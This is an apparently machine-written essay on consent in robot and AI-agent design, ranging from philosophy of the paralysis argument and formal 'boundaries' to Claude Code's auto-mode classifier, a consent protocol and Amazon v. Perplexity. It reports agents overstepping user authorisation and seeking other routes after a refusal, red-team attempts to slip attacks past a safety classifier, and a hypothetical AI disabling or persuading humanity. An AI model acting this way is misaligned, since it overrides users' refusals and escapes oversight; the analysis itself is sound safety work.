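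A strict consent rule leads to paralysis even more readily. MacAskill and Mogensen's argument depends on someone being harmed, whereas a rule against affecting people without their consent also forbids harmless effects. The robot cannot ask the strangers it affects for consent because it does not know who they are, and some of them do not exist yet.

Standing still does not always solve the problem either. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Staying put seems to be a way of killing. Maya's robot would face a similar problem if her father withdrew his consent while it was carrying him from his chair to his bed. It would have to put him down somewhere, and he may not have agreed to any of the places. Before starting each task, the robot should therefore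 work out how to abandon it safely.

If designers exempted every effect that passes through other people's free choices from the consent requirement, they would exempt too much. MacAskill and Mogensen give the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them on civilians and could buy them elsewhere. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator would order the killings. Likewise, the robot should not give Maya's door code to a caller who has threatened her.

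### People who do not exist yet

A consent rule has a stranger consequence when it covers people not yet born, because it then implies that having children is wrong. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) recounts an argument for this conclusion that the philosopher Seana Shiffrin and others have defended. The argument is that it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, that having a child seriously harms the child because every life contains serious harm, and that nobody can consent to being conceived. On this view, staying childless wrongs nobody, because people who never exist have no rights.

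Few people accept this conclusion, but D'Alessandro worries that a capable AI system might act on it, since it would not necessarily be restrained by the common sense and social pressure that keep people from following their principles to disaster. If it aimed to minimise the number of violations it would ever commit, it might kill or disable humanity now to prevent people from using it later to help create vast numbers of new people. If it also had to avoid committing violations along the way, it might try persuasion instead. That could still be dangerous if the system were superhumanly persuasive, since it would only need to win over a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else.

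Demski's robot would be much safer, because it needs consent for each thing it does. It could not touch anyone without consent just because somebody might misuse it later. If it accepted the argument about birth, it would refuse to work in a fertility clinic, which would be bad for the patients but not catastrophic. Designers should therefore require consent for each act rather than give a system the goal of minimising unconsented events.

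Designers could also apply the consent rule only to people who already exist, so that the robot could work in the clinic. But then the rule would not stop the robot from burying leaky batteries where only people born decades later will drink the water. To protect those people, the robot would need a separate rule against foreseeable harm.

### How much risk needs no permission

An AI system can rarely be certain that an act will not wrong anyone. D'Alessandro points out that if designers banned every act with any chance of serious harm, the system could not act at all. The obvious solution is to permit acts whose risk of serious harm is below some threshold, such as 1%.

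However, many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose that each of the robot's tasks has an independent 0.1% chance of seriously wronging someone who has not consented. The chance of wronging at least one person is then about 9.5% over 100 tasks (1 − 0.999^100) and about 63% over 1,000. Each task is within the robot's 1% threshold, but a single task with a 9.5% risk would not be, so whether the robot may do the work depends on whether its software counts the work as one task or 100.

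Designers could instead limit the total risk over the robot's lifetime. With a limit of 1%, the robot could do ten of these tasks, for a total risk of just under 1%, and would then have to stop for good. The total also depends on whether the risks are independent. If the only danger is that the robot's radio might interfere with a neighbour's pacemaker, then either every task is dangerous or none is, so a hundred tasks are no riskier than one.

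The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone about to press a button for a modest benefit, when the chance that it will kill one person is just below the threshold for acceptable risk. The person then learns that the button might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. If the threshold is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths rises from about 0.001 to about 1,000, yet a fixed threshold still permits pressing the button. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Mogensen and MacAskill The Paralysis Argument*, one commenter suggests limiting the foreseeable risk to each person, with soft thresholds that could depend on the benefits.

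Thresholds also provide no guidance when every option is above them. D'Alessandro's example is an AI system that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. The threshold forbids both and gives the system no reason to choose the thousand deaths. D'Alessandro quotes five requirements that Mitch Barrington proposed for a better theory. One is that benefits may justify small risks of violating a duty but never large ones. Another is that an agent who cannot avoid a violation should make it as mild as possible. D'Alessandro reports that no theory is yet widely accepted.

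### Narrowing the veto

The robot could do more if only some effects required consent. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) suggests that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, judged by what the agent can know beforehand. Driving to the supermarket may lead to somebody's death in a hundred years, but it does not make any particular person more likely to die, so the driver may make the trip. D'Alessandro believes this is the correct response to the paralysis argument.

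Under Unruh's condition, the robot would not have to account for hurricanes, but it would still have to account for foreseeable risks. Walking to the shop slightly raises the risk to everyone on the pavement, so the robot would still need a threshold below which it could act without consent. The condition also covers only harm. If the robot read the diary of Maya's son while he was at school and never told anyone, it might not raise his risk of harm, but he could still rightly object.

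MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar response, using a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with an AI system that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. Once a pedestrian steps into the road, driving on makes her death nearly certain. A robot that assessed the risk before each act would therefore brake, but one whose makers had assessed it only once, for the policy as a whole, would not. Assessing the risk before each act fits better with consent, because the pedestrian never agreed to the policy.

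Another option is to let the robot affect people without their consent if its owner or maker compensates them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes rights as a boundary around each person and asks whether others may cross it if they pay full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. He objects that people would fear being assaulted even if they were sure of being paid, and that those who lived in fear but were never attacked would get nothing. He also objects that full compensation gives the victim no share of the gains, whereas someone whose consent is needed in advance can bargain for one.

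According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick argues that a dominant protection agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because their methods would put everyone else at risk, but that it must compensate them. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, compensation is a sensible response to accidents that nobody could have asked about in advance. If the robot knocks over a neighbour's flowerpot, Maya can pay for a new one. But paying the neighbour would not make it permissible for the robot to enter the neighbour's bedroom.

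The most useful restriction gives people a veto only over what happens within a protected sphere, such as their body, home, belongings and private messages. The robot can then buy the last loaf without asking the other customers, but it still needs consent to lift Maya's father. Because hurricanes destroy homes, protected spheres do not solve the hurricane problem alone, but they do if designers also adopt Unruh's condition. The exact boundary of a sphere is still hard to define. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a commenter asks how much of a toxin one person may put into another, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath counts. Societies settle such questions with noise limits, safe doses and property lines, which vary from place to place.

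### Boundaries as a formal version of protected spheres

Some AI safety researchers have tried to define these spheres mathematically. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch defines the boundary of a living thing as the part of the world that approximately separates its inside from everything else, as skin or a cell membrane does. Critch divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts. For Maya, they are roughly:

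- Vₜ, the "viscera", or her insides, including her organs and thoughts
- Aₜ, the active boundary, through which she affects the world by moving and speaking
- Pₜ, the passive boundary, through which the world affects her, such as her eyes, ears and skin
- Eₜ, the environment, meaning everything else, including the robot

The boundary is a kind of "Markov blanket", a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once you know the state of the blanket, you learn nothing new about one side by observing the other. Critch calls it "directed" because A carries influence outwards and P carries it inwards. The definition also requires the living thing to make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

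Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks with mutual information, written Mut(X; Y | Z). This is the amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X if one already knows Z. The leakage inwards, which Critch calls infiltration, is:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg combines the results from every time step, for instance by taking their average or maximum. The formula measures how much knowing the state of the environment improves a prediction of Maya's next internal state and action, when her current internal state, actions and senses are already known. A similar formula for "exfiltration" measures how much her internal state affects the outside world without passing through her actions, as when a sensor reads her heartbeat from across the room.

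Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin every evening and, if it lands heads, sedates Maya through a skin patch that she cannot feel. She falls asleep at nine if she gets the drug and stays awake if she doesn't. Nothing she can sense reveals how the coin landed, so learning the state of the patch removes one bit of uncertainty about what happens to her next, and the infiltration at that step is one bit. If the robot rang a bell instead, the sound would reach her through her ears, and the infiltration would be zero.

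The formula can miss serious intrusions. If the robot sedated Maya every evening, the state of the patch would never vary, so learning it would remove no uncertainty and the infiltration would be zero. Mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another under φ, but designers need to know what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. To find out, they would have to compare evenings when they switched the patch on with evenings when they switched it off. The result also depends on the choice of Agg. If the robot tossed its coin only once in 80 years, on a date its makers had fixed in advance, the average infiltration would be tiny, but the maximum would still be one bit.

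Critch also distinguishes between crossing a boundary and violating it. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens through its own normal decision process, both have crossed a boundary but neither has violated one. Similarly, if Maya consents to the sedative by asking for it, the robot crosses her boundary without violating it. Critch speculates that living things tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries.

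### Does a boundary protect what consent protects?

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as "davidad", wants to use boundaries in a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), developers would keep a very capable AI system in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks that they could verify as safe. One condition would be that a plan doesn't violate human boundaries. Dalrymple doesn't expect this condition to cover everything people care about. It could forbid violence, for example, but could not guarantee a cure for cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary. Developers would have to specify some goals separately, such as clean water and air.

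Dalrymple defines an act as piercing a boundary if it makes the best model of the person as a separate decision-maker less accurate than it would otherwise have been. In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a commenter asked which of seven acts would meet this definition.

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses |
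| Destroying their food sources | Almost surely not | Separate goals must protect food and water |
| Withholding a cure | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to a nearby street |
| Giving them free food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade after they see someone else's advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but does not corrupt it |
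| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends how far the advert differs from normal persuasion |

A consent rule would lead to different answers in some of these cases, since hardly anyone would consent to having their food destroyed. A commenter on the compilation gives a larger example, in which AI systems run the whole economy until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI systems have violated no boundary. Chris Lakin, who compiled the posts, replied that breaking a promise to support people could count as theft, but this would extend boundaries to promises as well as bodies.

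Another commenter asks whether a virus violates a cell's boundary. The cell usually lets the virus in, so the membrane isn't broken. Cells also let in nutrients, so it is hard to explain the difference without appealing to the cell's preferences, which the concept of boundaries was meant to avoid. Dalrymple's definition suggests that the cell's later behavior distinguishes the two cases. A cell that takes in nutrients goes on behaving as a model of a healthy cell predicts, whereas an infected cell starts making viruses and the model fails. Dalrymple similarly says that providing people with resources is no violation if the resources are within the normal range and people keep their usual control over whether to accept them.

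This answer depends on what counts as normal. A model built with data from cells that were often infected would predict infection quite well. Dalrymple admits a similar weakness with advertising. People already live with manipulative adverts, so a system that used the same methods might not make the model any less accurate. He suggests extra rules, such as forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. A commenter replied that this was probably not an option, because governments and companies already use such systems to compete with each other.

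A more general objection is that no precise boundary can be both safe and workable. If it is narrow, a clever enemy can hurt someone without crossing it, for instance by harming people they love. If it is wide enough to include everything that matters to them, other people will cross it constantly, and the theory becomes one of implied consent, which would defeat the purpose of making boundaries more basic than preferences. This objection matters less for an agent that acts only with consent, because the agent could use the boundary to identify whom to ask and then rely on their answer. Dalrymple says that boundaries need something like consent. Without a way for people to open their boundaries, a machine that protected them might stop a surgeon from removing a tumour even though the patient had agreed to the operation.

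### When the robot should ask

Once the robot knows whose permission it needs, it has to decide whether to rely on inferred consent or ask. Suppose that an act is worth 10 points if the person consents to it and costs 100 points if they do not. Asking costs 1 point for the interruption and always gets a truthful answer. If p is the robot's estimate of the probability that the person consents, its options are worth:

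- staying idle: 0
- asking, and acting only after a yes: 10p − 1
- acting at once: 10p − 100(1 − p), which equals 110p − 100

The robot asks when p is between 10% and 99%. It stays idle below 10%, where 10p − 1, the expected value of asking, is negative. It acts at once above 99%, where 110p − 100, the expected value of acting, is more than 10p − 1.

| Estimated probability of consent | Stay idle | Ask first | Act at once |
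|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −94.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −45 |
| 95% | 0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 99.5% | 0 | 8.95 | 9.45 |

This fits Demski's example fairly well. The robot is more than 99% sure about the cream, so it adds the cream without asking. If it is 95% sure that a guest won't mind being photographed, it asks. When it cannot ask, it acts if it is more than about 91% sure, so it relies on predicted consent when somebody is asleep or unconscious.

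Under this rule, enough benefit can still justify a violation. If the robot is 99.5% sure of consent for each of 1,000 acts, it expects to act without consent five times, and it accepts this to avoid asking 1,000 questions. If a photograph of the party is worth 200 points to Maya whether or not a guest consents, the robot still gains 100 points, after the penalty, by photographing a guest who has just said no. Designers could raise the penalty from 100 to 10,000, but the robot would then ask whenever it was less than 99.99% sure, including about the cream on many mornings. They would do better to set different penalties for different acts.

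A hard constraint forbids the robot to photograph a guest who refuses, however much Maya wants the picture. But it gives the robot no way to choose when every option violates somebody's rights, as when it trips while carrying Maya's father and can only fall on him or on her son. The robot also can never be completely certain that somebody has consented, so in practice the constraint has to require that the probability of consent be above some threshold. A reasonable compromise is to treat a known refusal as final and, only when the answer is uncertain, to weigh a penalty for acting without consent against the benefit of acting. The robot would also need a ranking of violations for emergencies in which it cannot avoid them all.

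### What a proof would have to assume

Engineers could prove that the pricing rule earns the highest average score for the given point values and probabilities, and that fewer than 1% of the acts it performs without asking will lack consent, provided that its estimates are accurate. If the robot was 99.5% sure of consent but right only 97% of the time, it would make about 30 mistakes in every 1,000 acts instead of five, and asking first would have been better. The proof also assumes that people answer truthfully and that the penalty for asking is only 1 point, which is too low if the robot has to wake Maya's father at three in the morning. No proof could show that 100 points is the right penalty for touching someone against their will.

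To make consent a hard constraint, engineers would try to prove that, in a mathematical model of the house and the people nearby, the robot never crosses anyone's boundary without their consent. The model would have to include every way the robot can affect people, even through a wall. The real robot would have to behave like the modeled one and detect everyone present. Because sensors make mistakes, the engineers could probably prove only that the chance of a violation is below some limit. That limit would have to apply to the robot's whole working life, because small risks add up over time.

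Dalrymple's plan also depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that people can find an understandable set of measurable features of the future, such as boundary violations, that can feasibly be kept near zero, and that doing so would make humanity very likely to survive. A proof could show that a particular plan keeps these features near zero in the model, but not that the hypothesis is true. The mathematics is also unfinished. Critch's definition uses a single clock for the whole world. Dalrymple considers this clearly inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can influence which others.

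Consent is harder to verify than movement. Engineers might prove that the robot never lifts Maya's father until its software has registered a yes. But whether his nod was valid consent depends on what he understood when he gave it, and the proof would have to assume that the software judged this correctly.

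## Permission for what an AI agent does, and the people outside the agreement

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, an inbox or a payment card. Suppose Maya tells one to book a long weekend in Lisbon for herself and three friends. The agent needs the friends' dates of birth and passport numbers, which it can find in scans they emailed her for last year's trip. One friend, Leila, uses a wheelchair, and the airline and the hotel need to know that too.

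Maya has agreed to a result, but a computer can only allow or block particular steps. Developers translate her agreement into steps in four ways: scopes that she grants in advance, prompts before risky steps, gates in ordinary code, and signed records of what she authorised.

### From a yes to a set of permissions

A scope is a named permission, such as "read email", that a user grants when connecting a program to an account. Kadaboina (2026) argues in *Anumati* that scopes settle only whether a program may do something and cannot attach conditions, such as that the program must not keep or share the results. An agent with permission to read Maya's email may open the passport scans, but it may also read Leila's messages about her divorce to work out whether she would share a room. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that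 did more than they were asked while staying within the workspace they had been given. A permission set in advance may also not fit a later context, according to a survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). For example, Leila sent her passport scan for one journey, but the scope makes it available for every later one.

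An agent can ask for consent just before it acts, but the wording of the prompt often hides what the user is agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine, although approving it authorises anything the script contains. Maya's agent might ask whether it may submit a form to the airline without mentioning that the form holds three other people's passport numbers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the exact effect on the screen, so that Maya's approval would lapse if the agent then changed the passenger list. In a test on 97 harmless tasks, with software playing the user, agents finished every task with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But this protects users only against effects that the system asks about. If the designers required approval for payments but not for sharing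 personal data, Maya would approve the €1,200 payment without learning that the agent was also sending the passport numbers.

A refusal can also cover less than the person meant it to. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. If Maya stops the agent from uploading Leila's scan to a travel site, the agent may type the number into the site's form instead.

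A gate is ordinary code between the agent and a tool that blocks any call failing a fixed test. Maya's payment tool might reject anything above €1,500. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user's own permission rules run before any model judges an action. Gates behave the same way every time and the agent's reasoning cannot change the result, so they are the nearest thing deployed agents have to exclusion by design. However, they test only what their author thought of and what code can measure. Code can detect a passport number in a form, but not whether Leila minds sharing it. Designers could work around this by having the gate withhold her number until she has answered a message asking for it.

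A permission gate is also useless if the code behind it does not work as labelled. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. Two users allege in a lawsuit that Comet kept collecting the addresses of the sites they visited after they had switched collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court has yet tested the claim.

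A signed record states what the user authorised, and its cryptographic signature exposes any later change. If the airline charges €2,000, Maya can show that she authorised €1,500. Kadaboina notes that a signature proves who signed but not when, and that it cannot expose two parties who agree to rewrite their records. The parties can address this by storing a fingerprint of each record in an outside ledger.

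The record must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what happened, so it can contain the very information people wanted to protect. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) brought 30 experts together for a workshop in Spain. Their paper, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warns that such logs may themselves become surveillance. Leila's passport number and her use of a wheelchair could stay in a log for years after the trip. The paper suggests retention rules and logs that show each reader only what that reader is entitled to see. It adds that an agent often combines parts from several suppliers, so the person supervising it may see only the final output. Maya gets a booking confirmation and may never learn that the agent passed the group's details to a price-comparison service. Even if Maya's signature is valid, it is not evidence that Leila agreed to any of this.

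### How people answer the twentieth prompt

Prompts come closest to ordinary consent, because the agent asks and waits, but people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93%. Those rates alone are weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which is more telling. People apparently do think about a question when it is rare and concerns the whole task.

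Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). By these figures, 110 commands would have got past both the tester and the reviewer. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

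The testers had no code of their own at stake, so 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with its own product. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes don't explain why refusals fell as the number of prompts grew.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approve more of it and write 28% fewer comments. The paper leans towards habituation, rather than justified trust in the agents, as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Reviewers who had only gained trust could approve more code while still inspecting it as closely. The paper does not rule out that some of the reduced effort is sensible.

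Many users stop answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some involved both.

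The calculation of when a robot should ask assumed that asking always gets a truthful answer. Someone who clicks "approve" because they are tired gives neither a truthful answer nor valid consent, and the problem gets worse when a system learns from those clicks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes earlier work that reduces prompts by predicting a user's choices. If Maya approved 40 requests because she wanted to go to bed, such a system would predict that she would approve the 41st. The prediction might be accurate, but Maya would not have consented to that request, and the system would be predicting her fatigue.

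### Letting a classifier answer instead

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces constant permission prompts with a second AI model, the classifier, which reviews all but the agent's low-risk actions, such as reading files. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

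The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. Its instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user permits it. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of code branches, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission. The classifier therefore infers, thousands of times a day, whether users have consented, and they will never see most of these judgements.

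In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as approval of everything similar. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

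These failures of specificity could happen just as easily with the Lisbon trip. Maya said "book it for the four of us", and a classifier might reasonably infer that she meant the agent to send everyone's passport numbers. That inference would be correct about Maya but would give no evidence of whether Leila had consented.

In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to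 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. There are also some actions the classifier cannot approve. For example, users who want to send code or secrets to an outside service must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This is sensible, because a mistaken inference does the most damage when nobody can undo it.

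From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users get a notice and can switch back, but a person who ignores the notice has handed over the job of consenting without expressly agreeing to.

### Making an agent show that it read the terms

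Agents also accept other companies' terms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person the agent acts for, even if that person doesn't know about the contract. Maya may therefore owe duties to a hotel-booking service under terms that neither she nor the agent has considered.

Kadaboina's Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol is meant to fix this. Kadaboina had once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each customer accepted. The median customer spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that customers had accepted the terms but not that they had understood or followed them. An agent could read every clause and record its reason for each decision, which Kadaboina calls proof of adherence.

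The service first publishes its terms as a list of permissions, prohibitions and obligations, with a version number and a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The agent replies with a consent record, which must state for every clause whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. Before each use of the service, the agent logs which clause applies, its decision to permit, deny or escalate, and its reasoning. If the agent disputes a clause that lets the hotel service share guests' details with advertisers, the service must block the functions that clause governs, but the agent can still search for rooms.

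The consent record between an agent and a service can be in one of seven states. It starts as Idle and becomes PolicyFetched when the agent downloads the terms. It then becomes Accepted, Rejected or, if the agent disputes some clauses, Conditional. If the service changes its terms or someone changes the agent's model, tools or settings, the record becomes Stale and the agent has to consent again. The seventh state, GovernanceReview, exists only with an optional extension that can refer renewals to a supervising agent.

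Kadaboina described this cycle in TLA+, a formal language for specifying systems, and ran a program that explores every state the system can reach within set limits. It confirmed nine properties:

| Subject | What the check confirmed |
|---|---|
| Consent before use | No call to the service happens unless the record contains at least one full or conditional acceptance |
| Keeping records (two properties) | Neither the consent records nor the log ever gets shorter, and every log entry refers to a valid consent record |
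| Permission for each call | At least one logged "permit" on an undisputed clause precedes every call |
| Disputed clauses (two properties) | A disputed clause never receives a "permit" |
| Changed agent | No call happens after a change to the agent until it consents again |
| Renewal (two properties) | Changed terms or a changed agent eventually lead to new consent |

The check covered three changes of terms, two changes to the agent and four logged decisions for each consent, so it doesn't prove that the nine properties hold for longer histories. Some of the properties are also weaker than they appear. An old acceptance would satisfy the first one, as worded, even if a rejection followed it. The protocol's rules can block the agent as soon as the terms change, but the properties require only that consent is eventually renewed.

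The software adds little delay. On a laptop, computing the fingerprint of a ten-clause policy took 0.019 milliseconds and checking a log of 1,000 entries took 0.265 milliseconds, whereas a call to a remote service typically takes 20 to 100 milliseconds. These timings exclude network traffic and signature checking, which the software doesn't yet do. Kadaboina also built a demonstration in which a marketing agent used a data-analysis agent whose terms banned profiling individual customers. The marketing agent denied its own first request, which gave behavioural profiling as its purpose, and allowed its second, which was for statistical analysis.

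An agent that profiled customers while declaring "statistical analysis" would presumably have got through as well, because the protocol accepts the agent's own account of its purpose, understanding and configuration. Kadaboina concedes that a dishonest agent could create false evidence, but argues that breaches of explicitly acknowledged terms would be easier to pursue in court than breaches of today's unread ones. That is plausible for a ban on certain requests, but a duty to delete guests' data is harder to police because the agent would break it after the last logged call. The protocol doesn't cover Leila, since it records only what the agent agrees with the service on Maya's behalf.

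### When the website's owner refuses

Maya's consent doesn't mean the airline wants an AI agent on its website. Site owners can use a file named robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should not access. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covered 30 deployed agents. It found that only six had documentation expressly committing their crawlers to respect this file, and 16 had no clear statement.

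The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the assistant launched that it would not allow this, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on an earlier case, in which Power Ventures kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Under that approach, the assistant needed the site's permission as well as the user's.

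On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. Its opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), depends on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The law applies to persons, and the court considered the assistant a tool, so it concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity.

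The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide that a user's consent overrides a site's refusal. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant in other ways, or might control an assistant so closely that the company itself would be entering the site. It also noted that Amazon can still set terms for its own customers. Similarly, a shop that bans personal shoppers can ask a customer who brings one to leave, even though the shopper has not committed burglary.

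Amazon has since moved in that direction. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and it blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents breach terms "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports both moves. By December 1 the trial judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet made a final ruling on the dispute.

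If contract law prevails, the user carries more of the risk. Maya could lose her airline account because her agent broke terms she accepted years ago. An agent that does not identify itself also gives the site's owner no chance to refuse, which was central to Amazon's complaint. Perplexity chose not to send the short text that would have identified its agent to Amazon's servers.

Still, a company's refusal deserves less deference than a person's refusal to let a robot touch them. Perplexity claims that Amazon wants to protect its advertising, which agents do not look at. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed with civil liberties groups, warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. If people depend on a site, an owner who can veto the tools they use there has power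 over them. A reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves, let owners refuse them, and let courts strike down refusals that serve only to trap customers.

### Only systems that people have approved

In *AI Has No Rights*, Hodel and Kotut (2025) propose a much broader rule, under which AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. Before a system affects anyone, its operator would publish an "alignment statement" covering its purpose, data, energy use, likely risks and the people it will affect. Those people would then decide whether to sign an "approval statement", which sets how long the approval lasts and what happens if the system departs from it. They would be paid for the effort of understanding the system. Anyone could complain if a system affected them without their approval or in ways they had not approved, and the operator might be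 fined or have to stop.

In Hodel and Kotut's example, a teacher wants a language model to write quizzes and grade essays. The teacher describes the plan, and parents and school administrators approve it for a year, perhaps on conditions. If the parents later learn that the model's stated environmental impact was wrong, the teacher stops using it and can complain to the company that supplied it. This handles third parties better than ordinary terms of service because it involves the people affected from the start, not only the customer.

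The scheme is hard to apply when people disagree. If a class has 30 families and each is 95% likely to approve, the chance that all of them do is only about 21% (0.95^30). Hodel and Kotut suggest an approval score, the share of affected people who approve, but set no minimum. If one refusal can block the system, most classes will not get it. If a majority is enough, the system is used on families who refused, so the rule no longer requires their consent. The school could add a second model with different values, but that does not help a parent who wants no AI at all.

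Hodel and Kotut also write that a political or aesthetic disagreement alone may not justify a complaint. But people can withhold consent for poor reasons or for none, as when a guest refuses a photograph out of vanity. A complaints system that weighs their reasons is worth having because it protects them against harm, but it does not give them a veto.

The rule fits the Lisbon trip even less well. Hodel and Kotut count anyone whose use of a system affects others as one of its operators, so Maya might need an alignment statement for a weekend away. Her friends could easily approve it, but she could not get approval from the hotel clerk who receives the agent's emails, or from a stranger who pays more because the agent took the last cheap seat. Hodel and Kotut themselves call the idea "practically infeasible" and offer it as a contrast to rules that try to define one system fit for everyone.

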